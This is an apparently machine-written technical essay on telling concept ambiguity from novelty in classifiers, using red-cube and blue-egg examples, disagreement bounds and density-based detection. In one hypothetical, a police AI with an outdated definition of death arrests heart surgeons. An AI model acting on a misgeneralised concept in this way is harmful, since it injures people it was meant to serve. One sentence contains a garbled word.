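# Telling Concept Ambiguity from Novelty: Hypothesis Disagreement and Low Input Density

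## Two reasons to distrust a prediction

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort things into categories. Each thing it receives, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, is an *input*, and the category it assigns is the *label*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its labels match those that people gave to a set of examples. The classifier then labels inputs that nobody has checked, and somebody has to decide when to trust those labels.

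There are two reasons to distrust a prediction. One is *novelty*, where the input comes from a region with few or no training examples. The other is *concept ambiguity*, where the examples leave open which of several rules their labellers had in mind, and those rules may give different answers on this input. Practitioners tend to call both "out of distribution", the usual phrase for inputs unlike the training data. The two often occur together, but they can also occur separately, as a small made-up example shows.

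### Cubes and eggs

In the essay *Disguised Queries*, from Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, imagines a worker at a conveyor belt who puts red cubes ("rubes") in one bin and blue eggs ("bleggs") in another. Here, a classifier replaces the worker. It is trained on 500 red cubes labeled "rube" and 500 blue eggs labeled "blegg". In both groups the sizes average 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm.

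These 1,000 objects and their labels came from a probability distribution called the *training distribution*. In this example, it always yields either a red cube or a blue egg, with equal probability. Sizes follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of the objects measuring between 9 and 11 cm.

A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that assigns a label, or label probabilities, to every possible input, including inputs that never appeared on the belt. For example, the colour rule labels red things as rubes and blue things as bleggs, while the shape rule labels cubes as rubes and eggs as bleggs. Both rules label all 1,000 training objects correctly.

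*Input density* is how much probability the training distribution places near an input. It is defined only relative to a *representation*, the features used to describe and compare inputs. If size is the only feature, density peaks at 10 cm. A 20 cm object lies ten standard deviations above the average, where the bell curve is lower than at its peak by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The largest of the 1,000 training objects would typically measure a little over 13 cm. Novelty is low density at an input, so the 20 cm object is extremely novel.

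Now put four test objects on the belt.

| Test object | Colour rule | Shape rule | Novelty, judged by size | Concept ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm red cube | rube | rube | low | no |
| 10 cm red egg | rube | blegg | low | yes |
| 20 cm red cube | rube | rube | high | no |
| 20 cm red egg | rube | blegg | high | yes |

The small red cube gives no cause for concern. The small red egg is an ordinary size, but two rules that have been right on every example so far disagree about it. Both rules label the large red cube a "rube", but neither has been tested on anything near that size, so their agreement is weak evidence. The large red egg has both problems.

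Two entries in the table depend on choices that are easy to miss. One is the low novelty of the small red egg, which holds only if size is the whole representation. If we describe objects by colour and shape together, a red egg falls outside the *support* of the training distribution, the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. The 20 cm red cube is still inside the support, because a bell curve never reaches zero.

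The other is the "no" for the large red cube. The rule "red objects under 15 cm are rubes and everything else is a blegg" also classifies the training set correctly, but it makes the large cube a blegg. Almost any unfamiliar input becomes ambiguous if we allow enough contrived rules. *Hypothesis disagreement* occurs when hypotheses that fit the training data about equally well make different predictions on the same input. It is informative only if somebody could plausibly have meant those hypotheses.

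### The tank fable and the wrong question

People usually explain concept ambiguity with a fable about tanks. In the version in *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a page on the website Arbital, researchers train a neural network to detect enemy tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learns to tell bright pictures from dim ones instead.

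The tank story almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the network separates American tanks from Soviet ones, and in others it relies on the angle of the shadows. The story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, asked a speaker in the 1960s. The essay recommends using real examples instead, and Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give one in *Concept Extrapolation*. A classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, was in fact detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat it. For that classifier, an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung is the equivalent of the red egg, because it shows the condition without the drain.

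Yudkowsky adds to the fable an argument about the remedy. A person looking through the labelled photographs might notice several things the labels could mean, such as tanks, sunny weather or brightness. That person could ask which one the labeller intended, or produce new pictures that fit some of the candidates but not others. Computer science already has many methods in which a learner queries a human about selected inputs to locate a boundary with few questions, but Yudkowsky doubts that they would solve this problem. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the learner would probably find it first, and would then look for the exact cut-off by showing the user random fields of pixels at middling brightness. The user, with no idea what is going on, would correctly label them "not tanks", and the learner would conclude that only quite sunny pictures count, which is a more precise version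 of the wrong concept.

The same thing can happen at the conveyor belt if the sorter has settled on colour while the person training it means shape. The sorter presents eggs in various shades of purple to find out where red stops. The person answers "blegg" each time because it is an egg, and the sorter moves its boundary closer to pure red. It never presents a red egg, which would expose the mistake, because a red egg is an easy case under the colour rule.

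This argument is strong against a learner that holds one concept at a time but much weaker against one that keeps several, and Yudkowsky hedges, writing only that noticing ambiguity is "not obviously the same problem" as querying for a boundary. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) describe a learner that keeps several concepts in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their example, the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones. The learner picks out a picture of an American tank in sunshine for the user to label, and the label eliminates the brightness hypothesis. This method depends heavily on having the rival concepts before the questions begin, and generating them is a problem in its own right.

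That agenda also gives a reason to doubt that novelty and ambiguity need separate treatment. Taylor and her co-authors regard the technical challenge as the same one that other researchers had called robustness to distributional change, where a system detects that its inputs are novel and then behaves cautiously. In the tank case, they want a classifier to recognise that its training set has no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, which treats the ambiguity as missing coverage. The red egg is also both novel and ambiguous once the representation includes colour and shape, because the two rules disagree on exactly the combination that never appeared on the belt. But the large red cube is novel without being ambiguous, since a detector of unfamiliar sizes should flag it even though the colour rule and the shape rule agree on it.

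Some standard illustrations blur the distinction between ambiguity and novelty. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, Jessica Taylor describes a system that is trained only on house cats and dogs and then encounters a wild cat. Most people know that wild cats are cats, but the training labels don't settle the question. Ambiguity in this sense means not knowing which model is correct. A lion is ambiguous because "house cat" and "any member of the cat family" fit the training data equally well. But a lion also looks unlike anything in the training set. Like the 20 cm red egg, it is both ambiguous and novel, so it is a poor test for a score that should detect only one of the two.

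Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned the problem on different grounds in a comment on the Arbital page. He suggested that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say if shown two proposed classifications of an odd image, which would make the problem more about motivation than inductive ability. That may well be right for a system with broad knowledge of people, but a sorter that has seen only 1,000 cubes and eggs has no basis for predicting what its trainer had in mind.

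### Splintering

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, approached the problem through changes in how a system describes the world, and coined the term *model splintering* for one kind of problem these changes cause. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, explain it using the concept of death. For a long time, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain all occurred together, so a stopped heart was an adequate definition of death. Once surgeons learned to transplant hearts, a police AI that still used this definition would arrest the surgeons.

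The exact definition, in Armstrong's companion note *technical model refinement formalism*, takes a few steps. A model is a triple $M = (F, E, Q)$, where $F$ is a set of features, $E$ is a set of environments (possible combinations of values for those features) and $Q$ is a probability distribution over the environments. A second model $M^* = (F^*, E^*, Q^*)$ *refines* the first if a map $q$ takes some part $E^*_0$ of the new environments onto all the old ones, and if the new probabilities are at least as good there, by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. Now take a reward function $R$, which gives each old environment a score. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward function $R^*$ on the new environments that matches it wherever the two are comparable:

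$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \in E^*_0$$

Many functions usually meet this condition. Some of them are *natural*, which roughly means simple. If there is no unique natural refactoring, the refinement *splinters* the reward.

Armstrong's illustration uses rubes (red cubes) and bleggs (blue eggs). Let the reward $R$ count the rubes. "Count the red objects" and "count the cubes" are both simple, and both return 500 on the training set. Adding shape to a description that had only colour does no harm by itself, because the two counts stay equal as long as the belt carries only red cubes and blue eggs. If one red egg joins them, the counts become 501 and 500, and the reward has splintered.

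The word "natural" matters because contrived reward functions can also match the training data. One such function counts every red object except one particular rube that arrived after training. Without some restriction on these functions, a single extra ordinary rube would splinter the reward. The 15 cm rule raises the same problem. Armstrong asks for simplicity and lets splintering come in degrees, which is sensible but leaves the person building the detector to decide how simple is simple enough.

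The order of the steps can also hide an ambiguity. If the sorter first extends its reward to the wider world as "count the red objects", with colour as its only feature, and adds shape later, the only natural way to continue is to keep counting red objects. The ambiguity has then disappeared without anyone resolving it. Armstrong therefore wants each new model compared directly with the training environment. Yudkowsky's tank learner failed in much the same way, by fixing on brightness before anything could contradict it.

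Armstrong proposes using splintering to detect that a system has left its training distribution, even through features that nobody recorded during training. Suppose the sorter gains a sensor for metal content. In training, all the rubes contained palladium and all the bleggs vanadium, but on the wider belt many rubes contain vanadium. "Count the palladium objects" is now another interpretation of the old reward, and its disagreement with the others is the alarm, at which point Armstrong would have the system act conservatively or ask a human. However, this alarm can miss novel inputs. A 20 cm red cube containing palladium is far from anything in the training set, but nothing splinters because the interpretations based on colour, shape and metal all agree.

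One reader of the proposal objected that its link to out-of-distribution behaviour was weak. A classifier trained on small pictures of black cats and white dogs will go by colour. If it is then shown white cats and black dogs, it is out of distribution, but its features and probabilities are the same as before and no refinement has taken place. The reader concluded that going out of distribution happens to a classifier, whereas a learning system causes its own splintering. Armstrong asked why the difference was important, since lessons from one situation might carry over to the other. The reader answered that the two problems are prevented differently.Ређesigning the learning system prevents splintering, while out-of-distribution problems are avoided by improving the environment or helping the system notice that the environment has changed. The reader granted that once either problem has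 occurred, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what the system could do for itself at that stage, short of a shutdown.

The white cat is the same kind of case as the red egg, and the objection is right that two rules can disagree without any change inside the classifier. An engineer can compare the colour rule and the shape rule on a red egg without retraining the sorter or giving it a new feature. The formal definition handles this better than the informal description of systems changing their models. *Technical model refinement formalism* includes a refinement called "environment extension", which keeps the features and enlarges the set of environments. Its example is the move from a training environment to a wider test environment, which covers the white cats. Armstrong later expressed the same view in a podcast interview,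 AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), where he placed a trip to a slightly unfamiliar place and a wholesale change of concepts on one continuum.

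## What disagreement implies about training coverage

The red egg turned out to be novel as well as ambiguous once the representation included colour and shape. In general, two rules that are both accurate on the training distribution cannot disagree often there, so if they disagree often somewhere else, the inputs they disagree on must have been rare in training. But accurate rules may also agree about inputs far from every training example, so an input can be novel without causing disagreement.

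### The disagreement bound

Take two rules, $f$ and $g$, and draw an input $x$ with its label $y$ from the training distribution $P$. If the rules give $x$ different labels, $y$ can match at most one of them, so at least one rule is wrong. Every disagreement therefore comes with an error by $f$ or by $g$:

$$P\big(f(x)\neq g(x)\big)\;\le\;P\big(f(x)\neq y\big)+P\big(g(x)\neq y\big)$$

The two terms on the right are the error rates. With two possible labels, the disagreement rate equals their sum minus twice the rate at which both rules are wrong on the same input. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove a version of this bound for a fixed set of examples. If the best rule has error rate $R$ and a rival's error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher, the two disagree on at most a fraction $2R+\epsilon$ of the examples.

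On the original conveyor belt, the colour rule and the shape rule make no errors, so the bound on their disagreement is zero, and no red eggs arrive. If 2% of the training objects were instead red eggs, and the labellers called half of them rubes and half bleggs, each rule would be wrong about 1% of all objects. The rules would disagree on 2%, the most the bound allows. If the sorter then moved to a factory where 30% of the objects were red eggs, the rules would disagree on 30% of objects, fifteen times the rate in training. An engineer can calculate this increase without labels for the new eggs.

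The same bound applies to the contrived rule that red objects count as rubes only if they are under 15 cm. That rule differs from the colour rule only on red objects of 15 cm or more, which make up about one in seven million objects on the original belt.

A fixed pair of rules has one disagreement rate for each distribution of inputs, so a different rate means that the inputs have changed. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, make this precise in a theorem they call "Disagreement implies covariate shift". (*Covariate shift* is a change in which inputs occur, with the relation between input and label unchanged.) Draw $n$ fresh inputs from training and $n$ from deployment. If both come from the same distribution, the probability that the deployment batch contains more disagreements is at most

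$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-4^{-n}\tbinom{2n}{n}\right),$$

which is about 41% for $n=10$. It falls short of one half because the batches sometimes tie. If the true probability is higher than this, the inputs have shifted. One batch with more disagreements proves very little, of course, since that happens often by chance. The theorem doesn't require either rule to be accurate. Accuracy matters for the further conclusion that the disputed inputs were rare in training.

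Theorists also use the largest such change over all pairs of rules as a measure of how far two input distributions differ. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) gives the definition, known as the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence:

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{h,h'}\big|P(h\neq h')-Q(h\neq h')\big|$$

Here $Q$ is the deployment distribution, and $h$ and $h'$ range over all the rules under consideration. In the egg factory, this quantity is at least 0.28, because disagreement between the colour and shape rules rises from 2% in training to 30% in deployment. Searching every pair of rules in a large class is infeasible, so later methods hold one rule fixed and look for a single rival, as *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes.

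### Rare regions made of ordinary inputs

The bound limits the total probability of the region where two rules differ. That probability can be small because the density there is low or because the region is narrow. Suppose the sorter separates large objects from small ones, and two rules put the cut-off at 10.00 cm and 10.02 cm. They disagree on about 0.8% of the training distribution. But the density of training sizes peaks very close to 10.01 cm, so no novelty score based on size would flag a 10.01 cm cube.

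A whole deployment stream can consist of such inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) describe an adversary who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong and submits it repeatedly. They suggest that lung scans from a new disease could cluster in a similar way without any adversary, so that the group is suspicious even though each scan looks normal. Their algorithm, which abstains on some inputs, compares the whole unlabelled test set with the training set and looks for rules that agree on the training set but disagree on the test set. A detector that scores one input at a time cannot make this comparison.

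To estimate a classifier's error on new data, *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) assumes that the classifier disagrees with the true labels no more often in deployment than in training within an overlap region, where both the training density and the deployment density exceed some threshold. In the paper's experiments on randomly generated data, the difference between the two rates stayed close to zero. The assumption is safe if no input in the overlap is more common in deployment than it was in training. If some inputs are up to $c$ times as common, the disagreement rate in the overlap can be up to $c$ times its training rate. If a customer sends only 10.01 cm cubes, $c$ is very large even though every input is inside the overlap.

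### Pairs of rules and crowds of rules

The bound limits how often any two rules disagree, but not how often at least one rule in a larger set disagrees with the rest. Suppose the range of sizes is divided into 100 slices, each holding 1% of the training objects, and each of 100 rules follows the colour rule except in its own slice, where it swaps the labels. Each rule has an error rate of 1%, and any two disagree on 2% of objects, as before. But for every object on the belt, one rule now disagrees with the other 99. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) gives the general form, in which $n$ rules each err on a different point of probability $1/n$, so there is disagreement on every point.

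How quickly this happens depends on the kind of rule. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) shows this for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the rules are cut-offs, all those that differ from a given cut-off on at most 1% of inputs disagree only about the 2% of inputs around it. But suppose the rules are intervals, with one label inside and the other outside, and the true interval covers 1% of the line. Any other interval of the same width differs from the true one on at most 2% of inputs. Such intervals can lie anywhere on the line, so for every input, some of them disagree.

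The same gap appears in real data. Marx and colleagues studied 5,380 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will be arrested again. Among linear rules within one percentage point of the best rule's accuracy, the one that differed most from the best rule made a different prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one of these rules disagreed with the best rule. This second measure is called *ambiguity*, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports values of up to about 50% among models with similar accuracy.

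So disagreement by at least one good rule is weak evidence of poor coverage. The average disagreement over pairs of rules is more reliable, because it can never exceed twice the average error rate. In the 100-slice example it is 2% on every object, which is correctly low because hardly anything is in doubt.

### When the bound leaves room

The bound is tight when the rules are accurate. It is looser in two common situations, where rules can disagree heavily on inputs that training covered well.

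One is that the sample can be too small for how flexible the rules are. The bound uses error rates over the whole training distribution, and a rule can fit the sample perfectly but do badly on new objects. For example, a rule could memorise the exact sizes of the 500 training rubes, label red cubes of those sizes "rube" and label everything else "blegg". It would get all 1,000 training objects right but every new red cube wrong, so it would disagree with the colour rule on half of all new objects. The colour and shape rules are less of a problem because a person could have written them down before seeing any data. If two such rules agree on all 1,000 objects, we can say with 95% confidence that the region where they disagree has a probability below about 0.3%.

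Neural networks can behave more like the memorising rule than one might expect. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, but two networks trained on the same images in the same order, with different random starting weights, disagreed on about 31% of new images from the same distribution. Their error rate on such images was about 34%, so the bound allowed disagreement on up to 68%.

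Jiang and colleagues also explain why disagreement is usually close to the error rate, about half of what the bound allows. If a share $q$ of the networks label an input "rube", two networks picked at random disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the vote shares are also *calibrated*, meaning that a share $q$ of all such inputs really are rubes, a random network is wrong on them with probability $q(1-q)+(1-q)q$, which is the same number. When an *ensemble* (several models trained on the same task) serves as a warning system, much of its disagreement may therefore come from ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs.

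In the other situation, the labels are noisy. Suppose half the objects on the belt are grey spheres, which the trainers label by tossing a coin. One rule calls grey spheres rubes, another calls them bleggs, and both classify everything else correctly. Each rule has a 25% error rate. They disagree on half the belt, which is the most the bound allows, even though grey spheres are the most common object. More labels would never show which rule is better, because the labels for grey spheres are random.

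Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, derive a limit on the average disagreement among all the distinct ways in which near-best rules label a dataset. If the best error rate is $L$ and the rules may be worse by $\theta$, the average is at most

$$2(L+\theta)\big(1-(L+\theta)\big)+2\theta$$

With $\theta$ at 1%, the ceiling is about 4% when the best rule is perfect and about 40% when it is wrong a quarter of the time. They also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and recomputed the near-best decision trees. Average disagreement rose in most of the datasets and stayed about the same in two, which they think were noisy to begin with. They prove only that the ceiling rises with noise and have no matching lower limit.

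Label noise alone doesn't make good rules disagree. Suppose the trainers mislabel a random 25% of all objects. The best rule then has an error rate of 25%. If another rule differs from it on a share $d$ of objects, that rule conflicts with the given labels on three quarters of that share, so its error rate is $25\%+d/2$. A rule within one percentage point of the best can therefore differ from it on at most 2% of objects, although the simple bound, the sum of their error rates, would permit 51%. More generally, Hanneke states that if the best possible rule is among the candidates and no input's label is close to a coin toss, rules within $\epsilon$ of the best can differ only on a share of inputs no larger than a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. Good rules can disagree more in small samples, where a few odd labels can make them differ locally. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving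 Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, find that outliers whose labels no good model can predict may have this effect, and that correcting them can reduce it.

High error rates can also come from rules that are too simple for the task. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points in four equal groups, defined by two yes-or-no features. A point is positive if exactly one feature is present. No linear rule can express this, and the four best linear rules each misclassify a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, which meets the bound exactly, and the prediction for every point depends on which of the four is chosen. The data has no noise, and no group is rare. A richer set of rules would remove the disagreement.

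### Why novelty does not imply disagreement

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) use a thought experiment to question the common assumption that models which agree on familiar inputs will disagree on unfamiliar ones. (A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its possible weights instead of a single setting.) Suppose there are only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which give different answers on every possible input. The data come from a bounded region, and $g$ generated the labels. Once the learner has seen enough data to rule out $h$, only $g$ remains, so there is no disagreement inside the region or outside it.

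Suppose the sorter on the belt has only two hypotheses, the colour rule and its reverse, which calls red things bleggs and blue things rubes. The two disagree about every object, so the first correctly labelled cube eliminates the reversed rule. After that, the sorter assigns no uncertainty to a red cube, whether it measures 20 cm or 20 metres. This certainty is justified if one of the two hypotheses is correct for every object. If the trainer meant to sort by shape, the sorter will mislabel red eggs with no internal sign of the error.

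At the opposite extreme, the hypotheses include every possible way of labelling every possible object. Of those that fit the training data, half label any given new object a rube and half label it a blegg. They are therefore split evenly on every object outside the training data, including a red cube of 10.0001 cm. Whether disagreement follows input density depends on where a set of hypotheses falls between these extremes.

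Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, describe a case where uncertainty follows input density. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, specified by how strongly the function's values at any two inputs are correlated. With the RBF kernel, the correlation depends only on the distance between the inputs and fades as $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2\ell^2)$ for some chosen length $\ell$. Uncertainty at a new input is then a constant minus a sum over the training points, and that sum closely resembles a standard estimate of input density. Uncertainty therefore starts high everywhere and falls only near data.

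Even here, the choice of $\ell$ matters a great deal. The largest training object measures about 13 cm. With $\ell$ at 1 cm, its correlation with a 20 cm object is about $2\times10^{-11}$, so the training data barely constrain what the hypotheses predict for the larger object. With $\ell$ at 10 cm, the correlation is 0.78, and the hypotheses will largely agree about it. Henning and colleagues found that the resemblance to a density estimate breaks down altogether for common neural network designs.

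Training models to disagree on unfamiliar inputs helps, but their agreement still doesn't prove that the training data covered an input. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses an ensemble trained this way and acknowledges that its members may still agree by coincidence in regions they never trained on. In practice, high disagreement and low density often occur together. On tabular data, *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) finds that ensemble disagreement rises as density falls and is concentrated where density is lowest. An engineer would have to check whether this holds for other models and datasets.

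### The four combinations

Density and disagreement can therefore combine in four ways. The table uses the four test objects, with density based on size alone and the colour and shape rules as the only hypotheses.

| | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **High density** | The labels nearby have ruled out the rivals, or there never were any. *10 cm red cube* | The disputed region has little total probability, because it is narrow or because the representation omits what sets it apart. Otherwise the rules have substantial error rates, from a small sample, noisy labels or an overly simple set of rules. *10 cm red egg* |
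| **Low density** | The remaining hypotheses extend to this input in the same way, whether or not they are right. *20 cm red cube* | The training data left a difference between hypotheses open, and it shows at this input. *20 cm red egg* |

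## Choosing the features in which familiarity is judged

We can say whether a model has seen something before only after choosing a representation, and two sensible representations can give opposite answers about the same object, as the red egg example showed.

### Three scores for one egg

Half of the sorter's training objects were red and half were eggs. If we score an object by multiplying the frequencies of its separate features, a red egg gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A red cube also gets 0.25, so the two look equally familiar.

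If we instead count how often the features occurred together, a red cube scores 0.5 and a red egg scores 0, because none of the 1,000 objects was both red and egg-shaped. If the representation keeps only shape, the red egg scores 0.5, because half of the training objects were eggs.

A feature's *marginal* frequency is how often it occurs regardless of the other features, and the *joint* frequency is how often the whole combination occurs. A *novel combination of familiar features* is an input with ordinary marginal frequencies but a low or zero joint frequency. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, describe anomalies of this kind, in which no single feature has an extreme value, and mention fraud detection as one application. Multiplying the marginal frequencies gives the joint frequency only when the features are independent.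 On this belt, colour determines shape completely, so the product is badly wrong.

The shape-only score would be right if the trainer meant to sort by shape, since an egg's colour would then be irrelevant. But the training data don't show whether the trainer meant this, so an engineer who drops colour from the representation is assuming it without asking the trainer.

### How a change of coordinates changes density

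Dropping colour throws information away. With continuous measurements, the density ranking can change even when no information is lost.

Let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so the points 0.1 and 0.9 are equally familiar. If we record $y=x^2$ instead, we can still recover $x$ by taking the square root, but the density of $y$ is 5 at the point where $x=0.1$ and about 0.56 where $x=0.9$.

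The reason is that squaring squeezes small numbers together and spreads large ones apart. The interval from 0.10 to 0.11 holds 1% of the probability. After squaring, that 1% sits between 0.0100 and 0.0121, a much narrower interval. The 1% between 0.90 and 0.91 ends up between 0.8100 and 0.8281, which is wider than before. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact values:

$$p_Y(y)=p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

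For $y=x^2$, the derivative $dx/dy$ is $1/(2x)$, which is 5 at $x=0.1$ and 0.556 at $x=0.9$. With several features, the Jacobian determinant replaces the derivative and measures how much the change of coordinates stretches or shrinks a small volume.

Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, point out that linear changes of coordinates don't change how points rank by density. Converting centimetres to inches, or subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, multiplies every density by the same constant. Nonlinear changes can reorder points and even turn a peak into a trough. In an example from Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, the density of $y=z^2$ is proportional to $e^{-ky}$, which is highest at zero. The density of $z$ is proportional to $ze^{-kz^2}$,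 which is zero at the same point.

This happens even with ordinary coordinates. An 8 cm cube and a 12 cm cube are equally far from the average, so they have the same density by edge length. Suppose the sorter instead weighs the cubes, which are all made of the same material. Weight grows with the third power of edge length, so the density at the 8 cm cube is now 2.25 times the density at the 12 cm cube. The change hardly matters for the 20 cm cube, since it only multiplies a ratio of $5\times10^{21}$ by four.

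But if the sorter records each object's percentile in the training distribution, even the 20 cm cube no longer stands out. Percentiles are uniformly distributed by construction, so they all have the same density.

### Le Lan and Dinh's argument

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a density-based detector can fail even if its density estimate is perfect. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity, the verdict on an object should not change under any continuous, invertible recoding of its features. Such a recoding preserves the information about the object and doesn't change whether it is anomalous. An ideal classifier satisfies this principle. If the correct rule is "$x$ is above 0.5", it becomes "$y$ is above 0.25" after recoding. The squaring example shows that a rule that flags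 low densities violates the principle.

They then show how badly it can fail. Let $p$ be the true density, positive everywhere, and let $s$ be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. In one dimension, define a new coordinate

$$z=\int_0^{x}\frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

The derivative of $z$ with respect to $x$ is $p(x)/s(x)$. The change-of-variables formula divides $p(x)$ by this derivative, so the density of $z$ is $s(x)$. Any such score, even one that ranks every object in the opposite order, is therefore the exact density of the data in some coordinate system.

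Requiring the features to follow a known distribution, such as a standard bell curve, doesn't prevent this when there are two or more dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh flatten the distribution until it is uniform, rotate a small disc by half a turn so that two chosen points swap places (with the rotation fading to nothing at the edge), and then undo the flattening. The overall distribution is unchanged, but the two points have exchanged densities.

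Nobody would measure eggs in such coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely design features to mislead a detector. But they argue that default inputs have already passed through transformations that nobody chose with anomalies in mind, such as a camera's colour tuning, high-dynamic-range processing or downsampling. They also build an example from ordinary pixel values. Almost all the pixels are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. The blacks are spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times as large as the whites, so the densities are equal. A density threshold misses the white pixels, which a person would easily spot, and flags a rare dark grey that a person would hardly notice.

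Density can still be useful, but the argument shows that a density ranking depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the data, and that more data will not remove this dependence. The argument assumes that the density is positive everywhere. An input outside the support stays outside under any invertible recoding, so renaming colours and shapes cannot put a red egg into the training set. But if a colour sensor returns a continuous reading with a little Gaussian noise, the red egg has a tiny density instead of zero, and its ranking can again depend on the coordinates.

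### Replies to the argument

One reply is to give up the principle and state what the density is measured against. A density is probability per unit of something. At $x=0.1$ the density of $y$ is 5 per unit of $y$, but near that point one unit of $y$ corresponds to 5 units of $x$, so the density is still 1 per unit of $x$. If everyone agrees to measure density per unit of $x$, the result is the same whichever coordinate is used. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) gives the general version for a network's parameters rather than its inputs. Once a measure of volume is chosen, the peaks of a density taken relative to it are the same in every coordinate system. Anyone who gives this reply must still explain why equal steps in edge length, rather than in weight, should count as equal.

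The other reply is to score each input by the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q$ is the density of a distribution from which anomalies might come. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Kasieczka and colleagues tested the density alone and the ratio as scores on simulated data, and only the ratio performed equally well in every coordinate system they tried.

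Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that flagging inputs where $p$ is low amounts to using a ratio in which $q$ is constant. People who threshold density have therefore already chosen a $q$, usually without noticing. If $q$ is correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test misses fewer anomalies than the ratio test at the same rate of false alarms.

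But $q$ is a guess about future inputs, and it determines what the score can detect. Suppose $q$ mixes colours and shapes independently and leaves the sizes as they were in training. Each of the four combinations then has probability 0.25 under $q$, so a red cube scores 0.5/0.25 = 2 and a red egg scores 0. A 20 cm red cube also scores 2, the same as a small one, because size has the same distribution in both training and $q$. Suppose instead that $q$ contains only red cubes and blue eggs, with sizes spread evenly from 0 to 100 cm. The ratio then easily detects the 20 cm cube, but it is undefined for the red egg, which has zero probability under both distributions.

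Chan and colleagues conclude that choosing a comparison distribution and choosing a representation are largely the same act, which seems right. Amram and colleagues add that no test can be sensitive to every possible departure from the training distribution, so even with a better $q$, we must still choose which departures to prioritize. The practical advantage of a ratio is that this choice is easier to inspect, because an engineer can draw a hundred objects from $q$ and check whether they look like the unfamiliar objects the sorter might meet.

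### What label training throws away

For images, engineers often measure density in the features that the classifier computes just before it assigns a label, and rarely in raw pixels. Those features exist to separate the labels, so they may not capture what makes an input new.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give a small example. Two features each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label depends only on whether the first is positive, apart from occasional noise. The input (1, 1000) then arrives. Its second feature is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, but the best possible classifier ignores that feature, so a network has no reason to carry it forward. They call the general problem, in which unfamiliar inputs land on the same learned features as familiar ones, *feature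 collapse*.

van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that whether a detector should flag this input depends on what the second feature is. A wildly abnormal medical measurement should raise an alarm, but the network is right to ignore the feature if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for features that identify the whole training set as one kind of data, such as those that make every image an X-ray. If a representation keeps only what it needs to predict the label, it contains no information about those features. A classifier could label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur without representing his color. The theorem assumes this compression is complete, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may not happen in practice.

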